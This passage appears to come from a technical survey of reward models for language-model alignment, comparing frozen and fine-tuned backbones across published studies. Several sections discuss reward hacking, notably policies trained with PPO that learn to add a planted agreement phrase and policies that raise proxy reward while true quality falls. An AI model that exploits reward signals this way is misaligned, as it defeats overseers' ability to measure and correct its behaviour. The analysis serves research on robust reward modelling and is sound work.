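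With 400,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues' Gemma model reached 63.8% with a frozen backbone and 72.1% with LoRA. If the same network with random weights reached 54% frozen and 58% trained (invented numbers), pretraining would add about 10 points to the frozen model and 14 to the trained one. But if the random network reached 70% after training, the labels could replace most of what pretraining supplies, and the frozen model's low score would mean only that its head could not use them.

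To compare random and pretrained weights fairly, researchers would have to tune each version separately, because an untrained transformer usually needs a higher learning rate and more steps. They would also need to run the random versions with several seeds, since random weights differ from draw to draw. A network with billions of randomly initialized weights could probably memorize a few thousand preference pairs without learning anything that generalizes.

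The closest evidence comes from studies of a game agent's reward model, a robot-control policy and probes for grammar. None of these studies trains a randomly initialized transformer to score responses, so the bottom row of the table is empty for language-model reward models.

### A game agent's reward model

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied the RLHF procedure to an agent that plays a console game from the screen image. They first trained a transformer with 103 million weights to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. They then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs of a single task, which was to cross an island and reach one of three launch pads.

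The fine-tuned agent produced 1,000 runs for training a reward model and 1,400 for testing it. A program labeled pairs of runs, ranking runs that reached a chosen pad first, runs that reached another pad second and runs that reached no pad last. It broke ties in favor of the shorter run. The reward model passed the agent's hidden state at each moment of a run through a small nonlinear network and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

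Jelley and colleagues also replaced the agent's hidden states with random linear projections, which multiply each input by a fixed table of random numbers. The pretrained hidden states gave higher accuracy at every number of comparisons, and the random version varied a lot from run to run. With the pretrained hidden states, about 100 comparisons were enough for more than 90% accuracy. The researchers compared every run with every other, so 15 runs give 105 comparisons. They show the random version's accuracy only in a plot.

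A random linear projection is a weaker control than a random transformer. The agent's hidden states summarize about three seconds of play, while a random projection of a single moment presumably contains nothing about earlier ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the transformer's access to earlier frames. The pretrained features had also been tuned on successful runs of the same task that the reward model scored, and the labels had no human noise. The 90% figure is weak evidence of how well a text reward model would do with 100 human judgments.

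The same study includes full training from random weights, but for the agent rather than the reward model. An agent trained from scratch on the 300 runs failed to reach any pad in about 20% of attempts, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. The 300 runs alone were therefore enough to learn most of the task.

### Language-model weights in robot control

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started a control policy from GPT-2. Their method, LaMo, trains the network to predict the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and rewards. It adapts GPT-2 with LoRA, which trains only 0.7% of the network.

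Shi and colleagues also tested three degraded versions of GPT-2 as starting points: one with less pretraining, one pretrained on text with its words shuffled, and one with random weights. The shuffled version is a useful comparison because it learns which words are common but almost nothing about how they combine. They conclude that better language pretraining gives better control.

If the random version was trained like the others, LoRA left nearly all of its random weights fixed, so it falls between the two random versions in the table. The network was also a policy rather than a reward model, and its inputs were robot positions and game screens. Language pretraining could matter much more for a network that judges text.

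The main results in the LaMo paper include a comparison with the Decision Transformer, a transformer trained from scratch. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, LaMo averaged 47.9 on three tasks with rare rewards and the Decision Transformer averaged 36.5. On one kitchen task with only 1% of the data, LaMo scored 11.6 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.9. LaMo also has nonlinear input and output layers and an extra text-prediction loss, so pretraining doesn't explain the whole difference.

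An earlier method that also started from a pretrained language model scored only 23.8, well below the model trained from scratch. A pretrained model can therefore do worse than a randomly initialized one if the training method is poorly suited to it. Shi and colleagues found that LoRA did better than either full fine-tuning or fully frozen layers, and that the text loss reduced overfitting, much as it did in Yang and colleagues' reward models.

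### What a probe can learn from an untrained network

Researchers who probe language models have used random networks as a control for years, because a probe can learn a task by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained probes on GPT-2 with 117 million weights and on a copy with its weights reset at random. The tasks included naming a word's part of speech, labeling phrases, classifying named entities, labeling the role a phrase plays in a sentence, and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. These are the accuracies on the test data:

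| Task | Always the most common label | Linear probe, random GPT-2 | Linear probe, pretrained GPT-2 | Nonlinear probe, random GPT-2 | Nonlinear probe, pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6% | 38.8% | 89.6% | 47.9% | 94.0% |
| Phrase type | 35.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% | 45.2% | 82.1% |
| Named entity type | 15.9% | 29.8% | 87.8% | 35.9% | 88.4% |
| Semantic role | 33.4% | 48.0% | 77.4% | 53.1% | 84.1% |
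| Same reference | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by 26 points on the random network and by 77 points on the pretrained one. About a third of the probe's gain over that baseline therefore did not depend on pretraining. The share was about the same for semantic roles, about a fifth for phrases and entities, and zero for coreference, which depends more on context than on single words.

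An untrained transformer still gives each word its own random vector, and much of that vector remains at the last layer. A probe can learn that the vector for "dog" goes with the label "noun" even though the network has learned nothing about nouns. Li and colleagues found support for this explanation by giving every distinct word an arbitrary tag and training probes to predict it. On the random network, the linear probe scored 35.8% on the arbitrary tags and 38.8% on real parts of speech, so it was mostly memorizing words.

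The linear probe on the pretrained network scored 48.8% on the arbitrary tags. Pretraining makes words easier to tell apart, which helps the probe even when the labels mean nothing. A gap between pretrained and random features therefore doesn't by itself show that the pretrained network represents the property being probed.

The same reasoning suggests what a reward head could do on a random backbone. Suppose the head reads the average hidden state over a response of $T$ tokens, and the untrained layers pass the token vectors $E_t$ through almost unchanged. Then

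$$r = w\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot E_t$$

Each token has a fixed score, and the response's reward is the average of its tokens' scores. If "sorry" scores $-3$ and every other token scores 0, a ten-token response containing one "sorry" gets $-0.3$ and a ten-token response without it gets 0. The head could learn that people dislike refusals, but it couldn't distinguish a correct answer from the same words in a different order.

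A linear head on a frozen random backbone would probably beat 50% on most preference data. Even Kirin's rule based on length and hidden-state size beat 50% on Anthropic-HH, and word choice should improve accuracy further. The proper baseline for a frozen pretrained backbone is the score of the same head on a random one. This matters most for datasets such as Nectar, where response length may explain part of the probes' high accuracy.

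Li and colleagues also tested a readout that can learn very little by itself. They kept GPT-2 fixed, trained a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, and had the network predict the label as its next token. On the random network, this method barely beat always guessing the most common label (13.1% on part of speech), but on the pretrained network it matched or beat both probes. Success with this method is therefore better evidence about the network than success with a probe. A comparable test for a frozen reward model would be to prompt the language model itself to pick the better response.

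### Changing how much pretraining the backbone has had

Studies of language-model reward models compare different pretrained starting points instead of training from random weights. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, built reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion weights. They trained them all on the HelpSteer2-Preference data and tuned the learning rate separately for each model. They compared each model with the Llama 3 model in its size group, since half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 backbone. The best alternative in each group scored 3% to 14% higher, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did consistently well.

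The training set has only about 7,000 pairs, so one pass takes roughly 100 steps at a batch size of 64. In such a short run, most of the reward model's ability has to come from the backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change the results for some models.

They also followed one backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, through later stages of training. The developers of Tulu 3, a chat model built on it, released a checkpoint after each stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then DPO, then a final stage that rewards answers a program verifies as correct.

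| Starting point for the reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model | 83.2 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after all three stages | 80.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 11.3 points. The pretrained model without it scored 93.9 on ordinary chat pairs, nearly as high as the others, but only 53.7 on hard chat pairs, which is close to guessing, and 64.7 on safety. Much of the benefit of a "pretrained" backbone may therefore come from chat training. This matters for frozen models that start from instruction-tuned networks, such as Yang and colleagues' Gemma.

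The later stages lowered the score by 2.6 points and then by another 1.4. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that DPO made preferences harder to read linearly in a Llama model. Both results come from only a few models.

These checkpoints all come from after pretraining. Checkpoints saved during pretraining would be more informative, since they would start with the random network and show how many tokens a backbone must be trained on before a reward model can use it. Ahrabian and colleagues studied pretraining only indirectly, by estimating which kinds of text each model had seen. They measured the average log-probability each model assigned to a million documents from GitHub, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Adding these estimates to a formula that predicts RewardBench scores from four other benchmarks and model size cut the average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. The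 formula was fitted to few models, so the improvement may partly be overfitting.

### POLAR without its extra pretraining stage

Another way to vary pretraining is to add a stage designed for reward models. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, call their method POLAR. It trains a network to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. For each prompt, model A writes two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and model B writes one, $b$. The loss is

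$$-\log\sigma\big(r(a_1, a_2) - r(a_1, b)\big)$$

Here $r(a_1, a_2)$ is the score of $a_2$ given the prompt and a reference answer $a_1$. This stage needs no human labels, so Dou and colleagues could run it on 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 language models and checkpoints. For the model with 7 billion weights, it took about a week on 912 GPUs. They then fine-tuned the network on 150,000 human-ranked examples, which took half an hour on 16 GPUs.

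To measure what the extra stage adds, they skipped it and ran only the fine-tuning. Preference accuracy is the share of questions on which the reward model, given the best of three responses as a reference, ranks the second-best above the worst. The last column gives an 8-billion-weight policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after PPO with each reward model. The policy scored 56.5 before PPO.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Policy after PPO |
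|---|---|---|
| POLAR, 1.8 billion weights | 74.0% | 62.6 |
| Same, without the extra stage | 72.6% | 59.5 |
| POLAR, 7 billion weights | 76.3% | 63.2 |
| Same, without the extra stage | 76.5% | 60.8 |

Skipping the stage made almost no difference to preference accuracy, but it lowered the policy's score by 3.1 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger one. Those drops are about half and a third, respectively, of the total gain from PPO.

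Dou and colleagues call ordinary reward models "non-pre-trained" only because these models skipped the POLAR stage. Every model in the table starts from InternLM2.5, a language model pretrained on trillions of tokens. The results show what the POLAR stage adds to ordinary pretraining, but not how a reward model would perform if it started from random weights.

The reference response also contributes a good deal to accuracy. When Dou and colleagues removed both the extra stage and the reference, leaving an ordinary reward model, accuracy fell to 63.3% for the smaller network and 70.8% for the larger. The smaller POLAR network scored 66.3% after the extra stage alone, before any training on human rankings. The ordinary model of the same size scored lower even after training on the 150,000 ranked examples, but only the POLAR network had the best response to compare against.

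Dou and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary pretraining in small models (100 to 924 million weights) to find the best learning rate for the POLAR stage. In their fitted formula, the best rate falls by about 37% each time ordinary pretraining doubles. A backbone with more pretraining seems to need smaller updates, as the theory of feature distortion suggests. The formula can't be applied to a backbone with no pretraining, because it would predict an infinite learning rate.

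### Value biases that come with the backbone

Pretrained features also bring in preferences that nobody labeled. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten public reward models, including ArmoRM and Dorka's quantile models. Six were built on Llama and four on Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the prompts asked for the worst thing instead.

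They ranked the words by score and used a psychology dictionary to sort them into agency words and communion words. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friendship". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

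The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a rank drawn at random from one group would exceed one from the other about 61% of the time. The ten models also differ in size, training data and developer, so this comparison alone can't show that the backbone caused the gap.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference pairs, the same LoRA settings and two passes over the data. Every 1,000 steps they scored the whole vocabulary again. On 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing.

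Christian and colleagues repeated the training on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The gap shrank with more data, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third backbone, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with Llama persisted at the largest data size. They plot the word ranks for these matched runs, but the effect size of about 0.4 comes from the ten public models.

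The bias was already present in the language models. Before any reward training, Llama gave agency words relatively higher probability and Gemma gave communion words relatively higher probability. This held for the chat versions and for the versions with pretraining only. To compare the models directly, the researchers inverted the formula for the optimal policy that also underlies Yang and colleagues' GRM. The log of the ratio between two models' probabilities then acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted it to ignore words that neither model would use:

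$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give a word. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 give a score of 0.44. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log ratio but scores about 0.000003. By this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger backbones are unlikely to remove the problem.

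One-word answers are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies against their matched reward models to see whether the policies pick up the bias. They also tested only LoRA. Full fine-tuning might override the backbone's preferences with fewer labels than LoRA needs. A head on a frozen backbone might need more, because few preference pairs differ mainly in whether they favour freedom or love, and a head can't change how the backbone represents either.

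Methods that preserve pretrained features may also preserve these biases. Christian and colleagues examined Yang and colleagues' released GRM models, whose backbones continued to be trained to generate text during reward training. The Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference pairs, far beyond the point where the gap had shrunk in ordinary LoRA training. The GRM models were also trained on different data from the others, so the text-generation loss is only a possible cause.

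## Tests under shortcuts, distribution shift and optimization

A reward model that does well on held-out preference pairs can still fail in use. Robustness can mean accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses, which most comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned models have measured. It can also mean resistance to shortcuts, which are features that accompany good answers in the training data without making them good. Finally, it can mean that the true quality of a policy's responses keeps rising as the policy learns to raise its reward score. A frozen backbone could improve one of these without improving the others.

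### A planted agreement phrase

Researchers can test for shortcuts by planting one in the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) use questions in which the user suggests an answer. Each question has a correct response, labeled as preferred, and an incorrect one. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to some responses. About 80% of the training responses with the phrase were preferred, so a reward model could score well by rewarding agreement.

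Ng and colleagues' plain reward model was a small nonlinear network trained on embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model. They don't mention updating BERT, so the backbone was probably frozen. They tested the model on data in which the phrase went with the preferred response from 10% to 80% of the time. Its worst accuracy was 47%, no better than random scoring (49%).

A small calculation shows why freezing didn't help. Suppose a linear head can tell which of two responses is correct 65% of the time, and can always tell which one contains the phrase. If the two signals err independently, the best head weights each by the log of its odds:

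$$w_{\text{correct}} = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62, \qquad w_{\text{phrase}} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39$$

The phrase outweighs correctness whenever the two conflict. If the phrase appears in the preferred response in only 10% of the test pairs that contain it, the head is right on only that 10%. If the head could read correctness from a better backbone's features 95% of the time, its weight on correctness would be 2.94, and correctness would outweigh the phrase in every conflict. The head learns the shortcut in both cases, but the shortcut does less damage when the head can read real quality more easily from the features.

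Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion weights using LoRA, then optimized a policy against it with PPO. They sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With the plain reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of the prompts.

They then added a term to the reward model's training loss that penalizes differences between the score distributions of responses with and without the shortcut phrase. An unconditional version, which compares the two groups across all responses, lowered the figure to 62.64%. A conditional version, which compares them separately among preferred and rejected responses, lowered it to 19.78%.

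The conditional version probably did better because the unconditional one also penalizes a perfect reward model. If correct responses score 1 and incorrect ones 0, responses with the phrase average 0.8 and those without average 0.2, so the unconditional penalty moves the scores away from these correct values. Within the preferred responses, every score is 1, so the conditional penalty is zero.

The fall from 92.67% to 19.78% may overstate the improvement. If each response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, that chance would have fallen only from 99.8% to 96.8%, so the improved policy could still have used the phrase nearly every time. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the answers were correct in this test. In a related test on film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias but cut accuracy from about 74% to about 59%.

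The two studies used different backbones and measured different things, and neither compared a frozen and a fine-tuned model on the same shortcut.

### Features without the shortcut

Ng and colleagues' solution is to clean the features before training the reward model. They train a variational autoencoder, the same kind of compressor that LENS uses, to turn each text $T$ into two sets of numbers: $Z_C$, which should be free of the shortcut, and $Z_S$, which may contain it. The loss is

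$$-\mathbb{E}\log p(T\mid Z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(Z\mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_C, S)$$

Here $S$ is a label for the shortcut, such as whether the response contains the phrase. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the text. The second keeps the compressed numbers close to a distribution that can depend on $S$. The third, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly $Z_C$ depends on $S$, and training pushes it towards zero. Afterwards, a small reward network takes only $Z_C$ as input, so the second stage resembles a frozen-backbone reward model with edited features.

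Ng and colleagues also ran a test with shoe reviews, in which positive training reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the worst accuracy across test sets with different shortcut strengths. Ng and colleagues tried five strengths for the penalty from Wang and colleagues and kept the best.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Network on BERT embeddings | 47% | 31% |
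| Same, with Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Network on bias-free features | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

On the shoe reviews, most of the improvement in the table came from switching from BERT embeddings to the autoencoder's features. A network that used both $Z_C$ and $Z_S$ reached 55% accuracy. Removing the shortcut by dropping $Z_S$ added only 5 more points, although it cut a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

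If $S$ changes the distribution of the shortcut features enough, the method's theory guarantees that $Z_C$ holds exactly the information unaffected by the shortcut. But the theory defines bias-free features as those independent of $S$, which is a problem when the shortcut is correlated with correctness. In the planted data, about 80% of responses with the phrase are correct, compared with about 40% of the others. Strictly enforcing independence would therefore discard some of the information about correctness, much as the unconditional penalty does.

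The method also requires knowing the shortcut in advance. A second theorem removes this requirement by using several labelers. It shows that the features they all care about can be recovered, as long as no shortcut influences every labeler. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known shortcut.

### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer is a simpler remedy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied image classifiers that relied on backgrounds, such as water behind waterbirds. They froze the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer to a small set of images in which the background didn't predict the label. On the hardest groups of images, the new classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained with methods designed to prevent the problem. The networks had learned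 the birds' shapes as well as the backgrounds, but the original last layer had put too much weight on the backgrounds.

For the agreement phrase, this would mean training a reward model normally, then refitting its head on pairs in which the phrase appears equally often in preferred and rejected responses. In the toy example, the weight on the phrase would fall from 1.39 to zero and the weight on correctness would stay at 0.62. The head would then be right 65% of the time, regardless of which responses contained the phrase in the test data.

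Nobody appears to have published a test of whether last-layer retraining removes a known shortcut from a reward model. New heads on Skywork-Reward and its successor improved accuracy on other people's preferences, but those experiments used ordinary preference pairs with no known shortcut. Last-layer retraining also starts from a network already fully trained on the task, so its success is weak evidence about how a head on a plain pretrained model would perform.

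### Hidden states that spread during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can cause a problem that a frozen backbone avoids. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the fact that a linear head's score depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle $\psi$ between them:

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. Hong and colleagues found that the length of $w$ stayed near 1 throughout fine-tuning, so the gap had to come from changes in the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew steadily and varied more from pair to pair. They argue that this spread makes a reward model overconfident on its training data and unreliable on new data.

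A frozen backbone keeps the hidden states from spreading apart, so the head's weights grow larger instead, as they did in Tomihari and Sato's head-only training. An ordinary quadratic penalty on the weights limits that growth.

For fine-tuned models, Hong and colleagues propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which adds the squared average score of each training batch to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{c,i}+r_{r,i}\big)\right)^2$$

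$B$ is the number of pairs in the batch. Scores of 10 and $-10$ cancel, so the penalty doesn't act directly on individual extreme scores, although Hong and colleagues describe it that way. For randomly drawn batches, its expected value is $\mu^2 + v/B$, where $\mu$ is the overall average score and $v$ is the variance of the average score across pairs. The penalty therefore discourages giving every response to one prompt a high score and every response to another a low one, a difference that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain. Adding the same penalty to a frozen linear head would keep the problem convex.

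Hong and colleagues tested reward models with 1 to 3 billion weights on responses to new prompts, responses written by new language models, and both together. ArmoRM served as the gold model and supplied the labels. A plain reward model's rank correlation with the gold model was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when new models also wrote the responses. If there are no ties, the two models agree on about 85% and 79% of pairs, respectively. Responses from new models can therefore lower accuracy even when the kind of prompt doesn't change. The penalty gave the best results in every setting, and its advantage grew with model size.

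Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion weights on a public preference dataset and compared them on RM-Bench with the released Skywork-Reward model, which was trained on the same data. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. In its hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the right answer does.

| Reward model | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
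|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| With penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| With penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by up to 7.9 points, lowered it on easy pairs by up to 6.5, and left the overall score unchanged. A reward model that simply scored elaborate answers lower than before would show the same pattern.

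The effect on a trained policy fits that explanation. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, against both reward models, using $\lambda = 0.001$ for the regularized one. Response length on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, averaged 2,247 before reinforcement learning, 2,180 after training with the plain reward model and 1,337 after training with the regularized one. The length-corrected win rate rose from 2.59% to 8.41% with the plain model and 9.02% with the regularized one. That 0.6-point difference is too small to be meaningful on about 800 prompts, so the clearer benefit of regularization is that the policy did as well with much shorter answers.

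In a smaller run, the true score, measured by a gold model, levelled off halfway through training against the plain reward model but kept rising against the regularized one. The difference in results can't come directly from removing differences between prompts, because RLOO compares each response only with others to the same prompt. If the penalty helps, it must be by changing what the backbone learns.

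### Accurate reward models that train a policy slowly

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the size of the score difference affects how quickly a policy learns. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by $\Delta$. The slope of its expected reward with respect to the difference between the responses' logits (the numbers that determine their probabilities) is $0.25\Delta$. Cutting $\Delta$ from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change the ranking but makes the first gradient step ten times smaller.

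Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise with reward variance, the variance of the scores of responses that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit on training time rises tenfold. The limit also applies to the true reward, so a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. The result assumes very small learning steps and exact gradients.

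To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those from UltraFeedback. They also built a flattened version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between rewards. All the reward functions were on the same scale, so low variance means that a function barely separates the policy's responses.

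| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened version raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate models did. For about the first two epochs, a trained reward model worked better than ArmoRM. Later, the gains from the trained models levelled off, and the true reward sometimes fell. Across the seven reward functions, variance correlated at 0.83 with the first epoch's gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Seven is a small sample, and among the five trained models, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's responses.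 The researchers built the flattened reward to separate the two, and it gives the cleanest evidence that variance matters by itself.

They also trained several policies with four public reward models, including two of Yang and colleagues' GRM models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most, but the true reward did not rise with them.

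Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A frozen-backbone reward model that matches a fine-tuned one in accuracy, or in best-of-n, could still train a policy more slowly if the pretrained features hardly distinguish the policy's responses, because those responses would then get similar rewards. Nobody appears to have compared the reward variance of the two.

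### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the Tulu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, and measured the average score on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 brought the policy to roughly the DPO level, so differences in accuracy within that range had little effect on the policy's score.

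Reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different starting model from the policy's, often failed to improve the policy, including some with the highest benchmark scores. The mismatch was fairly mild, because Tulu 3 and the Instruct model share a pretrained ancestor and a tokenizer. Malik and colleagues still saw the failure when they changed the penalty for drifting from the original policy. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts.

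Low reward variance on the policy's responses is a possible explanation, though Malik and colleagues didn't establish it as the cause. A head on the policy's own starting model avoids the mismatch, whereas a head on an unrelated sentence encoder could have a severe mismatch. Neither case has been tested.

### Reading the policy's hidden states during training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes keeping the two models matched throughout reinforcement learning. The method, R2M, starts with a finished reward model and freezes its backbone. A small attention module, which learns which tokens to weight, reads the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response and combines them with the reward model's own hidden state $H$:

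$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega)\,\hat{H} + \omega H$$

Here $\hat H$ is the module's output. The weight $\omega$ starts at 1, so only the original reward model has influence at first. It then decreases along a cosine curve to a fixed minimum. After each policy update, R2M trains only the attention module and the head. The hidden states that the reward model receives change as the policy changes.

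The method uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the responses that the current reward model scores highest and lowest as a preference pair. If the reward model overrates a bad response, this training reinforces the mistake. A second loss term pushes the scores within a group apart to counteract the tendency of responses to become alike late in training. This term is 1.01 for four responses with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 0.79 for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it favours a single response standing out.

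*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that adding R2M to RLOO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for length. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose by 6.3 points. The paper also proves a tighter upper bound on the reward model's error when the policy's hidden states are useful, but a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower error.

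Two of the study's baselines nearly compare head-only with full training under the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One updates only the reward model's head at every step, and the other trains the whole reward model on preference pairs before reinforcement learning begins. But the first trains on the reward model's own rankings and the second on UltraFeedback's labels, so a difference between their results would reflect the labels as well as the freezing. The frozen backbone had also already been trained on preferences.

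### The comparison under reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have trained two reward models on the same preference pairs, one with a pretrained backbone frozen and one with the same backbone unfrozen, and then used reinforcement learning to optimize the same policy against each. Yang and colleagues' PPO and best-of-n curves cover only proxy reward models with unfrozen backbones. Sun and colleagues and Tao and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned reward models under the same best-of-n selection, and which type did better depended mainly on the amount and quality of the labels.

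Best-of-n sampling puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning can. Choosing the best of 500 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 5.2 from the original policy, while the divergence in Hong and colleagues' RLOO runs went well past 10. A reward model that ranks 500 ordinary responses well may not rank the unusual responses from such a distant policy well.

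It's unclear in theory whether a frozen or fine-tuned reward model would be more robust. Freezing the backbone prevents both the distortion of pretrained features and the spread of hidden states that Hong and colleagues describe. But a policy can get worse in ways the frozen features don't capture, without losing any reward. Fine-tuning can correct this only if the training pairs show those differences in quality.

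### Ensembles that share one pretrained model

If unreliable reward scores could be identified, training could avoid the responses that receive them. One approach trains several reward models and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble from a single pretrained model, varying the random initialization of the last layer and the sample of training data. The members' disagreement correlated only weakly with the actual error, and using it to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

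Suppose each ensemble member's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The typical disagreement between members is then $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is 0.71, which is a reasonable warning of error. With $\rho = 0.95$ it is only 0.22, although the members are still typically wrong by about 1.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. These generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both outperformed single reward models. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because even separately pretrained members made some of the same mistakes. Averaging can therefore reduce errors even when disagreement between members is a poor measure of them, as it did in Sun and colleagues' ensembles on shared embeddings.

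Reward models that share a frozen backbone differ only in their heads. Penalized linear heads trained on the same data are identical, so they never disagree. Training on different samples of the data gives slightly different heads, but their disagreement reflects only uncertainty about the labels and can't reveal a feature that the backbone lacks.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids running several networks by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one. The averaged model only approximates the ensemble when the networks are nonlinear, but it matches the ensemble exactly for linear heads on a frozen backbone, so an ensemble of such heads needs no more compute at scoring time than a single head.
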